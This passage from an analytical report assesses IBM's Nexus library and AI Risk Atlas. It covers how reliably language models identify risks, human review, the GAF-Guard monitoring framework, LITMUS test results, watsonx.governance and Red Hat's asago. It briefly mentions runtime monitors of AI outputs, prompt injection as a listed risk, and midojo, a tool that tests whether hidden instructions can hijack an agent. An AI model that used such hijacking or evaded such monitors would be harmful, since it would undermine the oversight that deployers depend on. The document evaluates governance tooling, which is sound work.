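Models can also miss things that are in the text. In a separate test, Daly and colleagues had language models extract facts from one AI model's documentation and compared the results with a hand-compiled list. With one method, a single run found 36% of the facts and three runs together found 52%, under a strict matching standard. Combining several runs might also help identify risks, though it would lengthen the list of risks.

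Lists can become too long because a model asked to find something will often produce an answer even when there is little to find. Herdel and colleagues saw this when they asked GPT-4 for uses of facial recognition in farming and environmental protection, where the technology has few applications. GPT-4 suggested ideas such as detecting plant diseases, then labelled them unlikely. A developer in the study found the full list of uses overwhelming, and a compliance officer faced with dozens of risks could well react the same way.

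Answers can also change between runs. IBM's newer risk identification notebook sets the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. This should make repeated runs nearly identical. An earlier version of *Risk identification* used a temperature of 0.7 in some sample settings. The questionnaire notebook contains two different answers about where the social media tool would operate. One lists monitoring teams and public relations departments, and the other adds customer service teams. It's unclear from the notebook whether both came from the same model and settings, so a firm should record these details with each list of risks.

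### What human review can catch

IBM relies on users to catch these problems by checking the model's output, which Vejsbjerg and colleagues describe as a first assessment. This should work fairly well for irrelevant risks, since a doctor or compliance officer can read a risk's definition and cross the risk off the list.

Review is much less effective at catching risks the library missed, because nothing on the list prompts the reviewer to think of them. To find them, the reviewer would have to go through the whole taxonomy, which is the work the library is meant to save. The developers of the medical chatbot could easily check all 12 of NIST's risks, but with the Atlas's 95 they would probably be tempted to trust the list.

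The experts in Herdel and colleagues' study may have deferred to the GPT-4 labels they were asked to check. For an application that gives medical advice, it would be safer if at least one reviewer wrote down the main risks before seeing the model's list, and then compared the two.

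## Which systems use Nexus and what their use shows

Catalogues list Nexus, and IBM researchers have built at least two systems on it. But no organisation appears to have published an account of using it to decide whether and how to deploy an AI application.

### GAF-Guard

The more ambitious of the two systems is GAF-Guard, short for Governance Agentic Framework. Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues (2025), in *GAF-Guard*, describe a group of software agents that assess an application before it goes live and monitor it afterwards. The agents use Nexus in the first two steps:

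1. The user describes the application, and an agent drafts answers to a questionnaire about it.
2. Another agent looks for risks using the description and each question and answer in turn, then combines the results.
3. The user corrects the answers or the list of risks. If only the answers change, the agent identifies the risks again.
4. GAF-Guard generates sample prompts, some relevant to the application and some not, to help it recognise "drift", which here means users straying from the application's subject.
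5. Once the application is running, IBM's Granite Guardian checks prompts and responses for the identified risks, while another agent checks for drift.
6. If either check finds a problem, an agent notifies the user.

Looking for risks once per answer probably catches more of them, but it also lengthens the list that the user has to check.

Mistakes in the questionnaire can also affect the monitoring, because GAF-Guard uses the application's domain to set up the drift check. For example, if GAF-Guard used the "Risk and Compliance" label that Granite gave the insurance assistant, the drift check might flag an ordinary question about a claim as off topic.

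Granite Guardian is also limited to monitoring problems that are visible in the text. Checking a chatbot's answers would not reveal, for example, that the origin of its training data is unclear.

The paper reports two experiments, but neither measures whether Nexus finds the right risks. The first tested drift detection on artificial prompts, some about software development and some about other subjects. Accuracy was highest, at 86%, when a language model scored each prompt against written criteria. It was 83% when the model was given examples generated for the application, and 66% with fixed examples. Without examples or criteria, the model labelled every prompt as relevant.

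The second experiment covered the whole workflow, using ten recorded runs for an application that handles customer complaints. A language model compared each run with a reference prepared by people. The system scored 0.92 for succeeding in a single attempt and 0.87 for succeeding in all three attempts.

These scores combine risk identification with the other steps, so a run could score well even if its list of risks was poor. Even if risk identification were scored separately, ten runs on one application would be too few to judge it. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that GAF-Guard isn't guaranteed to find every risk, which could be a problem if people deploy it without human feedback.

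### Labelling benchmarks with risks

The other system, *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025), collects information about a benchmark from its catalogue entry, data repository and research paper. A language model turns this into a standard description, or "card", of the benchmark's purpose, method and limitations. Nexus then suggests risks to add, based on the card's contents.

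This is a sensible use of Nexus, since IBM built it partly because benchmarks lacked risk labels. If the labels were reliable, a bank worried about hallucination could search for suitable tests by risk.

Auto-BenchmarkCard fact-checks the card by comparing its statements with the material collected earlier. This should catch a wrong dataset size, but it is a weak test of the risk labels because a benchmark's documentation may not discuss risks. The paper doesn't report how accurate the labels are.

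### A related test of risk identification

In November 2026, IBM researchers published the kind of test that GAF-Guard lacked, though for a different method. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) describe a system that searches the web for evidence that a given risk applies to a given application. They criticise methods that rely on worked examples because the results depend heavily on the choice of examples and the methods usually don't give sources. Both criticisms apply to risk identification in Nexus, and Tirupathi and Daly also co-wrote the conference paper on Nexus.

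The test used 320 pairs, each matching an application with a risk from MIT's taxonomy. For 200 of them, a language model rewrote a real incident from the AI Incident Database as a description of an application in which nothing had yet gone wrong. ChatGPT generated the other 120 pairs, in which the risk was not supposed to apply. The researchers compared LITMUS with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and worded each claim both positively ("is a risk") and negatively ("is not a risk").

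| Method | Wording | Real risks found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Positive | 199 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Negative | 200 | 55 |
| LITMUS | Positive | 196 | 33 |
| LITMUS | Negative | 177 | 11 |

GPT-OSS-120B found almost every real risk, but it raised false alarms in 27% of unrelated pairs with positive wording and 46% with negative wording. LITMUS did about as well with positive wording. With negative wording, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed 23 real risks, so it is also sensitive to how the claim is phrased.

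These figures make it more plausible that a language model asked to identify risks will list too many. They don't measure the accuracy of Nexus, which uses other prompts and, in IBM's demonstrations, much smaller models. The false alarm rates are also less certain than they look in the table, because they depend on whether ChatGPT correctly judged which risks don't apply.

### watsonx.governance uses the Atlas

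Companies are more likely to come across the AI Risk Atlas through watsonx.governance, IBM's commercial product for managing AI systems, than through Nexus. The product included the Atlas's risks before IBM released Nexus. IBM's *Completing a risk assessment* (2024), last updated three months before the first paper on Nexus, describes how an employee fills in a questionnaire about a proposed use of AI and the software uses the answers to select risks from its library. Risk owners then assess each risk. The proposal can't move to the next stage until they have approved every risk or marked it as not applicable.

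Nexus is meant to support this sort of decision, but the process doesn't require Nexus. In watsonx.governance, a person answers set questions, and the answers determine which risks are listed. Nexus can instead have a language model start from a free-text description, which takes less effort but makes it harder to trace why a risk is on the list.

Cassagnol and Hind, in *IBM enhances the capabilities of watsonx.governance*, describe three questionnaires:

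- One concerns the proposed use and can identify risks such as prompt injection.
- One concerns the model and can identify risks such as biased training data.
- One concerns the combination of the two and can identify risks such as hallucination.

The product can also run tests related to some of the Atlas's risks, so a company can compare models before choosing one. Cassagnol and Hind don't mention Nexus.

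IBM kept adding questionnaires after it released Nexus. IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service* lists a new one for AI agents on 12 December 2025, with questions about the agent's behaviour and the training of its underlying model. In *Securing AI Risk*, Sosa (2026) was still promoting a standardised assessment for agents the following April.

Vejsbjerg and colleagues report "exploratory use" of Nexus in an integration with one of IBM's flagship products. They don't name the product, but watsonx.governance is an obvious candidate. They mention strong customer interest but give no customer names or numbers, and "exploratory" suggests that customers weren't yet relying on the integration.

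The *Concepts* page in IBM's Nexus documentation states that many of IBM's enterprise customers have used the Atlas to think about the risks in their AI systems. That is evidence of demand for the list of risks, but a company can use the list without installing the Nexus library.

### asago

A newer project gives the Atlas a role in software that other companies are helping to develop. On 4 August 2026, Red Hat announced asago, short for AI Safety and Governance Orchestration, an open-source project to turn an organisation's written AI policies into working safeguards. It has four planned stages:

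1. **Risk mapping.** The software reads the organisation's policies and matches their requirements to risks in established frameworks.
2. **Risk assessment.** It creates and runs tests for those risks, tailored to the application.
3. **Risk mitigation.** It recommends safeguards based on the test results and records the reasons.
4. **Production deployment.** It turns the safeguards into configuration files for the platforms on which the application runs.

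Suppose a bank's policy forbids its chatbot from giving personal investment advice. asago would match this rule to a risk, generate conversations in which customers press for advice, and recommend a filter if the chatbot gave it. An auditor could then trace the filter back to the clause in the policy.

In its first stage, asago uses the Atlas. According to the announcement, it will connect policies to NIST's framework, the OWASP list and the EU AI Act through the Atlas. In a technical post on the launch, Red Hat describes a policy mapper that extracts risks from policy documents and maps them to the Atlas. Nexus instead identifies risks from a description of one application. A policy may cover dozens of applications, so asago still has to determine which of the policy's risks matter for each one.

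Neither the announcement nor the post mentions Nexus. The policy mapper could use the Nexus library, only its mapping files, or just the Atlas's list of risks. The mapping files would be an obvious shortcut, since they already link the Atlas to the NIST and OWASP lists. They would help less with the EU AI Act because the graph had no taxonomy for it.

Red Hat is an IBM subsidiary (SiliconANGLE, *Red Hat leads open-source project to automate AI governance*, 2026), so its choice of the Atlas isn't independent support for IBM's work. The project's partners are IBM Research and nine outside organizations: Microsoft, NVIDIA, Brave Software, Alquimia AI, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, North Carolina State University, Interdisciplinary Transformation University Austria, the Alan Turing Institute and the EvalEval coalition. The announcement includes statements from eight of the nine, and none of the statements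 mentions the Atlas or Nexus. These organizations have joined a project that plans to use the Atlas, but that doesn't show that they use Nexus themselves.

At launch, asago was in what Red Hat called its "project formation phase". Developers could already try the policy mapping code and a separate tool called midojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent. The remaining stages were mostly plans, and Red Hat expected the design to change. The launch documents give no example of an organisation taking an application through all four stages.

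### An outside contributor and critic

Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, provides the clearest evidence of involvement from outside IBM. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that Nexus now includes the firm's taxonomy, which was not among the eleven in the graph in November 2025. The taxonomy has 70 detailed risk categories, but Eticas publishes only the 32 it considers established. It uses the same five kinds of match as Nexus, which probably made it fairly easy to add.

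The Eticas taxonomy could help fill a gap in Nexus, because it has mappings to the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. For example, Eticas lists its entry on leaks of personal information as an exact match for the Atlas's "revealing personal information in output", and also links it to Article 15(5) of the Act. If Nexus imported both mappings, a company could trace the Atlas risk to the relevant legal provision. The paper doesn't make clear whether the integration includes them.

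Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider IBM's framework one of the most serious attempts to make a risk taxonomy usable in practice. But they argue that it focuses too much on automated detection and too little on governance and process. In their view, most real incidents come from organisational failures, such as not requiring anyone to check a system for unfairness before it goes live.

This criticism applies more to GAF-Guard than to the graph, which contains far more actions for people to take than automated detectors. Many of the actions concern governance. But Nexus can't make anyone carry out the actions, and the systems IBM researchers have built on it automate the work around them. Eticas also has a commercial interest in the question because it makes its money from audits.

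The integration shows that an outside organisation's work can get into Nexus. It doesn't show that Eticas uses Nexus in its audits.

### Listings and usage figures

Three listings help people find Nexus but give little evidence of whether anyone uses it. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it under its old name. The entry's section for users' experiences contains no use cases, and the OECD states that it doesn't vet or endorse the tools it lists. The AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM co-founded, has a page on Nexus that mostly quotes the project's own description. The LinkML registry, a directory of projects that use the same modelling language as Nexus, gives the project's status as "unknown" and IBM as the contact.

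The few available usage figures are small. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report that the online demonstrator had received over 5,700 visits by the time of their March 2026 conference paper. Some of these will have been repeat visits or visits by people who looked at the page and left, and they don't report how many visitors entered a description of an application.

DepScope, a website that tracks software packages, recorded 77 weekly downloads of the library on 23 April 2026. It gave the project full marks for maintenance and security but 0 out of 20 for popularity. Download counts are a rough measure of use, because automated systems can inflate them and they leave out anyone who copies the code from GitHub. The package had also been under its new name for only a few months. Even so, 77 downloads a week is very few for a project intended as a shared foundation for AI governance.

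Some companies may be using Nexus privately, since anyone can run it without telling IBM and companies rarely publish their internal approval records. But without a public example, outsiders can't tell whether Nexus has ever led a company to change or reject an AI application.

### Dependence on IBM

Nexus depends on IBM more for people than for technology. IBM supports four ways to run the language models the library needs. Two are IBM platforms, one of them for internal use only, and the other two are Ollama and vLLM, open-source tools that a company can run on its own computers. IBM also provides a template for writing extensions, although the package page lists only one, the link to ARES for testing attacks.

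A small group develops Nexus. The GAF-Guard paper shares all four of its authors with the conference paper on Nexus, and the Auto-BenchmarkCard paper shares three of its four. If the group moved on to other work, the licence would let anyone else continue the project, and companies could keep using their copies. But the mappings would gradually go out of date as NIST, OWASP and others revised their lists, unless someone else took over checking them.
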